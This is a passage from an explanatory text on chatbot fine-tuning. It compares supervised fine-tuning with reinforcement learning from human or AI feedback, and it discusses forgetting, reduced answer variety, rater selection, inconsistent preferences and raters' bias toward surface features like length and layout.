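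These results are now mainly of historical interest because they show how much rankings helped when base models were much weaker and contractors wrote the demonstrations, usually in a sentence or two. Developers now have far better demonstrations, which may leave less for rankings to improve.

### When a stronger model writes the demonstrations

Sharma, Keh and colleagues tested this in 2024 in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, using language models in place of people. A teacher model wrote the demonstrations, and an AI rater chose between answers. Popular recipes at the time took demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and feedback from GPT-4, a stronger model. A chatbot's improvement after the feedback stage could therefore have come from the feedback method or just from the stronger model.

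The researchers took prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and trained each base model in three ways:

- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then direct preference optimization (DPO) on the other 90%, with GPT-4 choosing the better answer in each pair.
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

The results come from AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model, here GPT-4, compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. GPT-4's feedback raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points for every base model except the weakest, Llama 7B. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the feedback recipe for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Anthropic's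 Claude took GPT-4's place.

The test favoured feedback because GPT-4 chose between answers in both training and evaluation, with the same instructions. But it may also have favoured imitation, since GPT-4 could prefer answers that resemble its own.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the result with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile and the untrained student's on the 40th. Feedback on 500,000 pairs of the student's answers improves the student, but less than copying the teacher would, because the pairs contain hardly any answers good enough to reinforce. The exact solution to the RLHF objective has the same limit, since each answer's new probability is a multiple of its old one. Feedback could do better than copying if the student sometimes produced answers above the teacher's level.

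Sharma and colleagues caution against extending their conclusion to human feedback. People who write thousands of answers may lack the incentive or knowledge to write detailed ones, but they can still prefer a detailed answer when they see it. InstructGPT's short demonstrations are consistent with this. An AI rater, by contrast, may need more computation to compare two answers than to write one, because it has to process both in full.

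The answers that raters preferred can also serve as demonstrations. In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) fine-tuned two small models on only the preferred answer from each pair in Anthropic's public collection of ranked answers, using GPT-2 for harmlessness and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for helpfulness. The improvement was negligible when scored by separate reward models. SFT on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts worked better, and on the harmlessness prompts the fine-tuned model's answers scored higher than GPT-4's.

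The preferred answers may not have been much better than what the small models could already write. Training on those answers alone also discards the comparison with the losing ones. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it counts against the simplest account of RLHF, in which rankings work by picking out good answers for the model to copy.

### The same demonstrations with a different objective

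To test the training objective, researchers can keep the demonstrations and change how the model learns from them. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, turned demonstrations into a reward. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers. A separate model converts each answer, and the demonstrated one, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The reward is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings:

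$$r(x, y, y^*) = \frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y)\rVert\,\lVert E(y^*)\rVert}$$

Here *y* is the model's answer, *y*\* is the demonstration and *E* is the embedding. The reward is highest when the embeddings of *y* and *y*\* point in the same direction. An answer that gives the demonstrator's advice about the egg in different words can therefore score well, although SFT would lower the probability of those words. The weakness is that a reply with "twelve" in place of "six" might also score well, because most of its meaning is the same.

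On AlpacaEval, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 21.0% of comparisons after SFT on 100,000 demonstrations and 26.3% after reinforcement learning on the same demonstrations. It won 30.7% after SFT followed by reinforcement learning, the same order as in InstructGPT. The training used no rankings or raters, so some of the benefit of the second stage must come from something other than human preferences.

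The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Wang and colleagues used different software for the two methods, and in the Qwen models they set the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, ten times as high for SFT as for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also used more computation, since the model generated eight answers to every prompt. It also changed both the objective and the source of the text, which was now the model's own answers.

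Sun and van der Schaar also built a reward from demonstrations. They first fine-tuned the small model on GPT-4's answers, then trained a reward model to tell the small model's answers after fine-tuning from its answers before. Both sets came from nearly the same model, so the differences were more likely to reflect what the demonstrations had improved. They did not train the reward model to tell GPT-4's answers from the small model's, because it could have succeeded by recognising verbs or formatting that GPT-4 tends to use, which have little to do with quality.

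They ran best-of-*n* sampling with this reward model and, separately, with one trained on human rankings. GPT-4 then compared the selected answers with ordinary ones from the fine-tuned model.

| Reward model trained on | Helpfulness: won | Helpfulness: lost | Harmlessness: won | Harmlessness: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 93.2% | 2.9% | 67.7% | 17.6% |
| Human rankings | 94.3% | 2.1% | 48.6% | 25.4% |

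The remaining comparisons were ties. The two reward models did about equally well on helpfulness, and the one without human rankings did better on harmlessness. The models were small, and GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the comparisons, which may have helped the first reward model. Still, much of the gain seems to come from generating several answers and selecting by any reasonable score, whether or not that score comes from human rankings.

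### Does it matter whose answers the model learns from?

Sharma and colleagues also tested the common assumption that ranked answers should come from the model being trained, by swapping the ranked pairs of two models. After DPO, Llama 7B had a win rate of 45.0% with pairs made from its own answers and 47.6% with pairs made from Mistral 7B's. Mistral 7B had a win rate of 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's. The standard errors were about 1.7 points, so the swap made little difference, far less than the choice of base model did.

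This is only a partial test. Each pair in the study's main experiments combined one answer from the fine-tuned model with one from the teacher, so only half the answers in a model's own dataset were its own. The researchers chose this mixture because it worked better than pairs of the model's own answers. The model also generates no new answers during DPO training, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model keeps learning from new answers as it produces them.

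Most later research on that question uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics or science problems. It bears only indirectly on human rankings, because a program checks the answers. A confident tone or pleasant manner doesn't raise the score, and there is no reward model trained on people's choices for the chatbot to exploit. But with either kind of feedback, the model learns from scores on its own answers, so this research can help explain what such learning contributes.

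### The debate over generalisation

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu and colleagues argued that SFT is prone to memorising its training data, while reinforcement learning can carry over to tasks outside it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared the methods by training copies of the same base models on the same dataset. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

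| Test | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| Science exam questions (SciQ) | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| Medical exam questions (HeadQA) | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |

Both methods taught the model mathematics about equally well, but SFT lowered its scores on all the other tests shown, while reinforcement learning mostly didn't. However, the two models were trained on different text even though the dataset was the same, because SFT used a teacher's complete solutions and reinforcement learning used only the outcomes of the model's own attempts.

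Some of the gaps may also have little to do with knowledge. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so guessing gives 20%. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, scored 20.1% before training and 50.5% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is unlikely to have added that much common sense, so the model probably contained many of the answers already and became better at giving them in the form the test requires.

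Shi and colleagues' study of the models' internals is consistent with this. They looked for features (recurring patterns of internal activity) that were stronger in the reinforcement-learning model on questions only that model had answered correctly. Disabling a small set of these features made that model worse across different tasks, and strengthening them made the base model better. The base model improved without further training, so it must already have had at least part of the ability.

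Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, object that such comparisons give SFT too little data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning, which used eight attempts at each problem, raised the model's average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT used only one correct solution per problem and generalised less well.

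The researchers then enlarged the SFT dataset to match the number of solutions generated during reinforcement learning. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, SFT did almost as well as reinforcement learning on the other tasks. With about 138,000 solutions, the total number of attempts, it did equally well, even though about 98,000 of them had wrong final answers. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong solutions still contained correct steps. Larger datasets also included more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, which the model could use elsewhere.

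With one solution per problem, training on solutions from the model already trained with reinforcement learning led to better generalisation than training on solutions from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model. With the full-size dataset, training on a mixture of 90% solutions from the reinforcement-learning model and 10% from Qwen3-14B beat reinforcement learning.

This shows that SFT can pass on what reinforcement learning has found. It doesn't show that developers could have skipped reinforcement learning, which produced most of the winning data. The test format may also have affected the results again. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with up to ten options per question, the model scored 45.7 after reinforcement learning and 1.1 after SFT on single solutions by Qwen3-14B. Random guessing would score about 10, so the model trained with SFT was probably failing to state its answers in the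 expected form.

### Expert solutions in the model's own words

Karan, Chen and Du (2026) most clearly separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the text's source in *Finetuning with Sampling*. They kept the ordinary SFT loss but rewrote the demonstrations into text that the model was more likely to produce before training.

Let *C* be the set of all answers that are equivalent to the expert's, for instance because they use the same information and reach the same result. Among all ways of choosing answers only from *C*, the one closest to the model's existing behaviour keeps the model's own relative probabilities:

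$$p_C(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y\in C]}{\sum_{y'\in C} p(y'\mid x)}$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the answer is in *C* and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the model would give the demonstrator's exact reply about the egg with probability 0.02, and other replies with the same advice with a total probability of 0.06. A model that always gave the demonstrator's reply would have a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of −ln 0.02, or 3.91, from the original model. A model that gave only replies with that advice, in their original proportions, would have a divergence of −ln 0.08, or 2.53, so training can produce the same advice with a smaller change to the model.

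The researchers can't list every equivalent answer, so they approximate this distribution by repeatedly revising a draft. The software starts the draft with the expert solution in the prompt, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new continuation. It accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours text the model would probably have written without the expert's help. The software does this ten times for each block of 32 tokens. By the paper's formula, a solution of the maximum length, 1,856 tokens, requires generating about 269,000 tokens.

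Karan and colleagues tried this on chemistry, mathematics and medical questions, and also measured older abilities, such as general knowledge. They compared it with self-distillation, in which a model learns to match, on its own answers, a copy of itself that is given the expert solution. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the new task and, after the slash, the average for older abilities.

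| Training | Chemistry | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 / 59.7 | 31.5 / 42.2 | 35.3 / 59.7 |
| SFT on expert solutions | 61.8 / 52.0 | 24.3 / 38.9 | 44.8 / 35.3 |
| Self-distillation | 61.8 / 56.8 | 26.7 / 40.4 | 46.6 / 50.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 45.7 / 41.4 | – |
| SFT on revised solutions | 66.0 / 58.6 | 49.5 / 42.0 | 45.8 / 51.6 |

The chemistry and medical results are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the mathematics results are for a 3-billion-parameter one. In mathematics, SFT on the original expert solutions made the model worse, but SFT on revised versions of the same solutions improved it more than reinforcement learning did. Both SFT runs used the same loss function, so the difference came from the text. Qwen did worse with solutions revised for an Olmo model than with any of the other methods. Reinforcement learning after SFT on the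 revised solutions raised the mathematics score further, to 54.5.

The medical questions are the closest of the three to ordinary chat because their answers are open-ended. For these questions, Karan and colleagues also had the model rewrite each expert answer once in its own words. SFT on these rewrites gave 45.7 on the medical questions and 51.2 on older abilities, almost the same as the full method. A developer who wants a chatbot to learn from human demonstrations might therefore get much of the benefit from a single rewrite of each demonstration.

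### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Researchers call a model's loss of earlier abilities during further training catastrophic forgetting. In a severe example from the table, SFT on medical answers cut the average score for older abilities from 59.7 to 35.3. Among these, school mathematics fell from 91.8 to 36.4.

In 2025, Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with SFT, and that forgetting correlates with the KL divergence from the starting model. They attributed the advantage to on-policy training. A model that learns from its own answers is trained on text it was already fairly likely to write, so it tends to stay close to the starting model, while SFT can pull it towards text it would almost never have produced. Karan and colleagues found that more revision steps brought the chemistry data closer to the model, and accuracy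 tended to rise.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar contrast in general instruction following, which is closer to what chatbots do. SFT on one of their datasets lowered Llama 8B's MMLU-Pro score from 33.0 to 23.1, while reinforcement learning on the same demonstrations left it at 32.7. But SFT raised the model's coding score more, from 37.2 to 44.5, compared with 40.2 after reinforcement learning. SFT also used a learning rate thirty times as high for this model, which would by itself make forgetting more likely.

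Reinforcement learning doesn't always protect old abilities. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B with reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. They also fine-tuned both models on solutions by Qwen3-32B. The Gemma model then did worse on all the tests outside mathematics, while the Qwen model improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. Cheng and colleagues think the Qwen solutions suited a Qwen model better, which agrees with the finding that solutions revised for one model can be bad for another.

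KL divergence may also be an unreliable guide to forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model kept more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model, even though its KL divergence from the original was larger. The researchers instead point to attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. They identified 297 heads that mattered for the original model's answers to chemistry questions. About 68% of these still mattered after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after SFT.

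The experiment used one small model and began reinforcement learning where SFT had ended, so it doesn't compare the two methods from the same starting point. The researchers measured KL divergence on the tests of earlier abilities, and measuring it on the science questions might have ranked the models differently.

The most direct evidence about human rankings is older, and it shows that reinforcement learning from them doesn't prevent forgetting. InstructGPT's scores on public tests fell during reinforcement learning, its last training stage, so Ouyang and colleagues added pretraining text to that stage. A stronger KL penalty should have helped if distance from the starting model were the whole explanation, but it substantially reduced the reward and never fully restored performance on two reading-comprehension tests. Adding pretraining text worked better, though the model still did worse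 than GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation.

### Less variety in the answers

Ranked feedback can also narrow the range of answers a chatbot gives. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that RLHF models generalised better than SFT models to unfamiliar inputs but produced considerably less varied text. The models it tested are old by now, but the trade-off follows partly from the training objectives.

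Sun and van der Schaar explain the gain by the direction in which each method measures KL divergence. SFT averages over the demonstrators' answers, so the model has to give some probability to everything they wrote. Mode-seeking methods, such as the adversarial training that the two researchers discuss, average over the model's own answers. Suppose half the demonstrators explain how to boil an egg in one sentence and half use numbered steps, while a model always uses one sentence. Averaged over the demonstrators' answers, the divergence is infinite, because the model gives numbered steps a probability of zero. Averaged over the model's answers, it is only ln 2, or about 0.69. The KL penalty in RLHF also uses the second direction, with the starting model in place of the demonstrators.

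Training on the reward can then greatly amplify a mild preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the single sentence. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the chatbot starts out using both styles equally and β, the size of the KL penalty, is 0.1, the best solution to the RLHF objective uses the single sentence 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters prefer numbered steps.

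Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen3-14B before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and had a language model identify the strategies used. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may be new to the model, and others may have been too rare to appear in 16 samples.

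A model with fewer strategies can do better on its first attempt but solve fewer problems over many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 30% chance of solving one problem and a 1% chance of solving another. After training, its chances are 80% and zero. Its average success on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 40%. With 1,024 attempts, however, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model could solve only the first. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern often, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely managed, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's success from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

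## Whose judgement ends up in the training data?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can turn a 60% preference among raters into a style that a chatbot uses 98% of the time, as in the egg instructions example. A few dozen people can therefore influence how a chatbot writes to millions. Developers publish little about these people, and the group that OpenAI hired for InstructGPT in the early 2020s is still one of the best documented.

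### OpenAI's contractors and their instructions

Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors with a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to cause strong negative feelings, and ranked several answers to customers' prompts. The rough pass mark for both tasks was 75% agreement with the researchers. Candidates also answered some sensitive prompts, and the researchers graded these demonstrations from 1 to 7, with a rough pass mark of 6. OpenAI wanted a team that could recognise sensitive speech for many groups but couldn't legally hire people by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to do this.

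Nineteen of the roughly 40 contractors answered a voluntary survey. The published percentages work out to 14 people under 35 and 17 with a university degree. Eighteen appear to have given a nationality: four were Filipino, four Bangladeshi and three American, and seven other countries had one person each. More than half the team didn't reply, so these figures are only a rough guide.

The contractors also followed instructions from OpenAI. When they ranked answers for training, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because this was "what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues explain that training a model to refuse harmful requests would have raised difficult design questions, because different products need different limits and a model might learn to refuse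 innocent requests too.

A contractor could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders at different stages of the project without changing her mind. The reward model learned only from the earlier ranking. The finished model usually did what users asked, even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic output than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

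Even the evaluation instructions allowed exceptions, letting a much more helpful answer win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject wasn't a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, contractors had to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. They could also ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room.

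Instructions to contractors can have unintended effects. OpenAI told its contractors to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting the limits of one's knowledge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that contractors rewarded hedging and that the reward model learned to do the same, but they didn't test this.

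OpenAI's customers also influenced the data through their prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. At least 96% of the data was in English.

### What the agreement figures mean

The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. That rate could come from a split of about 84 to 16 on every pair of answers, or from unanimity on 45% of pairs and an even split on the other 55%.

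A reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right about 84% of the time under the first possibility, but only about 73% under the second. The real reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors whose rankings they had trained on. This is close to the best possible result under the second possibility, but well below it under the first. To find out which is nearer the truth, OpenAI would have needed several people to judge each pair. To save money, it had only one contractor label most comparisons.

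The small drop to 69.6% for contractors outside the training groups suggests that the models mostly learned preferences that the contractors shared, plus a few individual ones. But all the contractors had passed the same test of agreement with the researchers and followed the same instructions. The experiment shows that a reward model can predict the choices of similar colleagues, which is easier than predicting the public's.

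OpenAI had a second group of raters who took no screening test and whose judgements it didn't use for training. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened contractors did. The reason isn't clear, but the result doesn't suggest that screening made raters more consistent with each other. The second group's preference for InstructGPT is weak evidence of wider appeal, partly because these raters came from the same two suppliers as the screened contractors. Another reason is that plain GPT-3 failed so often that people with very different values could agree that InstructGPT was better.

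### Demonstrators' words and raters' choices

Through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a chatbot picks up its demonstrators' vocabulary, level of formality, factual knowledge and way of declining requests. For example, a British demonstrator might write that the pan of eggs goes on the "hob" while an American might write "stove", and SFT trains the model to use whichever word appears in the demonstration.

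Raters can only choose among words that a model has already written, but even a slight preference for a rare word can make it much more common. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a text that contains "delve" to the same text without it, and the starting model writes the version with "delve" 1% of the time. With β at 0.1, as in the egg instructions example, the trained model would write that version about 7% of the time.

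In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2025), Juzek and Ward identified 21 words, including "delve", that had become much more common in scientific abstracts, probably because scientists were using language models. They found no evidence that the models' architecture, algorithms or training data explained the overuse. A comparison of models was consistent with a role for RLHF, but in an exploratory online study, people seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), the same researchers asked participants to choose between versions of a text, as raters do, and the participants systematically preferred versions that contained certain words.

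This makes the link to raters plausible but doesn't prove it. The second study shows that people who compare texts can favour such words, but its participants weren't ChatGPT's raters, whose choices OpenAI hasn't published. A difference between a base model and the finished chatbot could also come from the demonstrations.

A popular explanation for why chatbots overuse "delve" is that many raters lived in African countries where the word is more common in formal English. Of the InstructGPT contractors who gave a nationality, only one, a Zimbabwean, was from Africa, although OpenAI may have employed other people for later models. Newer chatbots could also have learned the word from older chatbots' answers, which developers often train them on, rather than from raters.

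### How opinions differ between groups

Users may care much more about a chatbot's opinions than about whether it writes "delve" or "explore". *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine language models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The gap between the models and the American public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer than base models to the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans. One of them gave President Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%.

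InstructGPT's contractors were mostly graduates, which fits part of this pattern. But the study compared finished models, so it doesn't show whether the shift came from the raters, their instructions or the demonstrations. The views in a model's answers may also differ between a conversation and a multiple-choice test.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected the PRISM dataset (2024) to record who prefers which answers. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the populations of the United States and the United Kingdom. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and scored the replies. Each score is linked to a profile of the person who gave it. Ordinary preference data rarely includes such profiles. The researchers found that the choice of participants affects which models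 rank highest.

A more varied group of raters may not be enough if the answers they see are all alike. For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied more than the answers of 21 leading models. If all four candidate answers to a question about family life recommend independence from one's parents, a rater who values obedience can't express this by ranking them. The researchers therefore had a model generate deliberately varied candidates. Their dataset, Community Alignment, contains nearly 200,000 comparisons by more than 3,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

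### Whom raters are supposed to represent

Whether a narrow group of raters is a problem depends on why their judgement should count. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible reasons:

- Extension: raters apply the developers' own judgement to cases that the developers have no time to decide.
- Evidence: raters help to establish something, either a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or what a community thinks.
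- Authority: raters have some right to decide how the chatbot behaves, because they are a representative sample of the people it affects.

InstructGPT mostly fits the first. Ouyang and colleagues write that they are "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and for that purpose it makes sense to reject candidates who often disagree with them. Coyne places Anthropic's early RLHF work, also from 2022, under evidence. Anthropic let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't select them by agreement. It hoped that varied data and "the wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking.

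Agreement between raters is a sensible test of quality if they are trying to copy the developers' judgement or establish a fact, because a disagreement then means that someone is wrong. If their rankings are supposed to reflect the views of a population, 72.6% agreement may accurately reflect how divided that population is. Selecting raters who agree with the developers would then make the rankings less representative.

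Coyne also argues that unclear instructions may themselves lower agreement. OpenAI told its contractors to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but a contractor might not know whether to apply the company's policy, her community's standards or her own. Coyne warns that a developer can appear to have handed over decisions it still controls if it presents its raters as independent but selects and corrects them to match its own views.

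In commercial practice, as Lambert's *Preference Data* describes it, annotators seem to extend the developer's judgement more than they exercise their own. The developer and a data company agree on long instructions that set priorities and cover unusual cases, and a professional workforce then applies them. Some applications also ask ordinary users to choose between two answers. Depending on the application, the developer may train on these choices or only use them to compare models.

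### Answers without a settled opinion

All three of Coyne's models assume that a rater's answer expresses a judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on research into opinion surveys to argue that it often may not. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse showed that when people answered the same political questions months apart, many of their answers were only weakly related. He concluded that some people had no opinion and had answered only because someone asked. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

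Other people form a preference when asked, and the question's wording can affect the result. For example, they choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate, although the two descriptions mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues call these constructed preferences. Unlike non-attitudes, they carry some information about what a person values.

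The clearest examples come from PRISM, where one participant saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a participant scored identical replies from the same model at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and one as a real but unsettled opinion. They attributed the other four to confusion or inattention, including one in which a participant gave 91 to a reply that only repeated the prompt.

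These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only cases in which people had contradicted themselves. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a reason to prefer one score to another. They couldn't imagine one for a greeting, so they counted all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks as non-attitudes.

A second test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that differed in wording but, in their view, asked for the same thing. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. But in 70.8% of cases the scores were within 15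 points, so people were usually fairly consistent.

Both datasets use scores on a 100-point scale. Choosing the better of two answers is simpler, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. A rater who has never thought about boiling eggs can still reject a reply that gives the boiling time as twelve minutes. The problem is more serious for judgements about harm, political neutrality or emotional support, which developers increasingly ask raters to make.

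### Does filtering remove noise or people?

One response is to drop the inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues tried a drastic version of this on PluriHarms, removing the less consistent half of the raters. They report that this reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average.

The researchers also simulated small projects by drawing five raters at a time and taking a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. A verdict can change easily when the raters are closely divided, so these numbers don't show which half was right.

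The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. The researchers grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided that variation by the variation expected in random selections of the same person's scores. The measure therefore compares scores for different requests, whereas the "Hello" example compared scores for the same reply.

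One rater might score four requests about privacy at 85, 90, 90 and 95. Another might give 10 to a request for a company's public address, 20 to a question about privacy law, and 90 and 95 to two requests for help in tracking a former partner. If their scores vary about equally over the whole dataset, the second rater counts as less consistent, although she may have read the requests more carefully. Filtering for consistency would remove her and keep the rater who scored all four requests as harmful. This could explain part of the 13-point difference.

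Some evidence suggests that the filter doesn't exclude particular social groups. Age, education, income, political views and several other traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency among 97 raters, though the sample was too small to rule out modest differences. But the raters it removed were more permissive about harm, so a developer using this filter could lose a point of view without losing any demographic group.

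Repeating questions is a better way to find noise because it compares raters only with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds about $250 to a $5,000 project. The test would flag a rater who scores the same greeting 10 and then 100, but not one who consistently disagrees with her colleagues. It also wouldn't reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, if both are consistent. InstructGPT's screening instead measured agreement with the researchers, so it could exclude someone with stable but different views.

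Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model or the chatbot trained with it. They recommend giving doubtful answers less weight as an alternative to deleting them.

### The case for averaging

A developer could instead keep every rater and rely on the size of the dataset. If raters make independent mistakes and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of five will be right about 84% of the time. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, which Coyne mentions as a reason to use majority votes on questions of fact. Even when each pair has only one rater, the reward model learns from many similar pairs, so some errors cancel out.

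When raters choose at random, the order of preference also stays the same. Suppose that 80% of raters with an opinion prefer the first of two answers, but half of all raters have no opinion and choose at random. The first answer is still chosen 65% of the time, though the difference in reward shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62. A preference that varies with context can be useful too. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that if someone chooses one answer in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference.

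However, the smaller difference matters when the reward model weighs one quality against another. If raters often choose at random on questions of harm but have firm views on tone, tone will count for more than it would if they had firm views on both. Averaging also doesn't correct errors that raters share. If each of five raters has only a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because the wording misleads them all, their majority will be right only about 32% of the time, and adding more raters would lower that figure further.

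The average judgement can also be the wrong target even when no rater has made a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text would disproportionately affect a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to raters from that group. Developers can do this only if they know who gave each judgement, which PRISM's profiles make possible.

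## Which surface qualities do raters mistake for good answers?

Checking whether an answer is right takes effort, but a rater can easily see whether it is long, confident or neatly laid out. If raters use such features as shortcuts, the reward model learns to score them highly, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to produce more of them. Researchers have measured this bias for length, confidence, layout, familiar wording and persuasive argument. The bias is hard to correct because each of these features can also make an answer better.

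### How a shortcut reaches the chatbot

Suppose raters compare two replies to the egg question. One is a plain sentence with the right time, six minutes. The other has a heading, numbered steps and "twelve minutes" in bold. Let *c* be the share of raters who notice the mistake and reject the second reply, and let *s* be the share of the remaining raters who prefer it for its layout. The wrong reply wins a majority if

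$$s(1-c) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If *s*, the share of raters who choose the tidier reply when they notice no mistake, is 70%, the tidy but wrong reply wins most comparisons unless at least 29% of raters notice the mistake. When both replies are correct, the tidier one wins 70% of the time. The reward model therefore learns to favor tidy layout from comparisons on every subject, but it can learn the right cooking time for eggs only from comparisons about eggs.

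A rater's general impression can also affect her judgement of specific faults. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) sometimes showed crowd workers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant, but they should have been no more likely than others to contain factual errors or contradict themselves. The workers still marked both faults more often in them. The researchers suspect that the workers quickly formed an opinion of the whole answer and then judged its details to match. Another group of workers gave each answer an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered this score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

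Demonstrations can pass on the same features, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the chatbot to match whatever the demonstrators did. But overoptimising a reward can exaggerate these features far beyond anything a demonstrator wrote, which SFT doesn't aim to do.

### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, and Stack uses votes from Stack Exchange. For RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, with instructions that made one worse.

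The researchers grouped answers from before and after reinforcement learning by length, in ranges of 20 tokens. They then compared the two sets' average rewards within each group, where length could make little difference.

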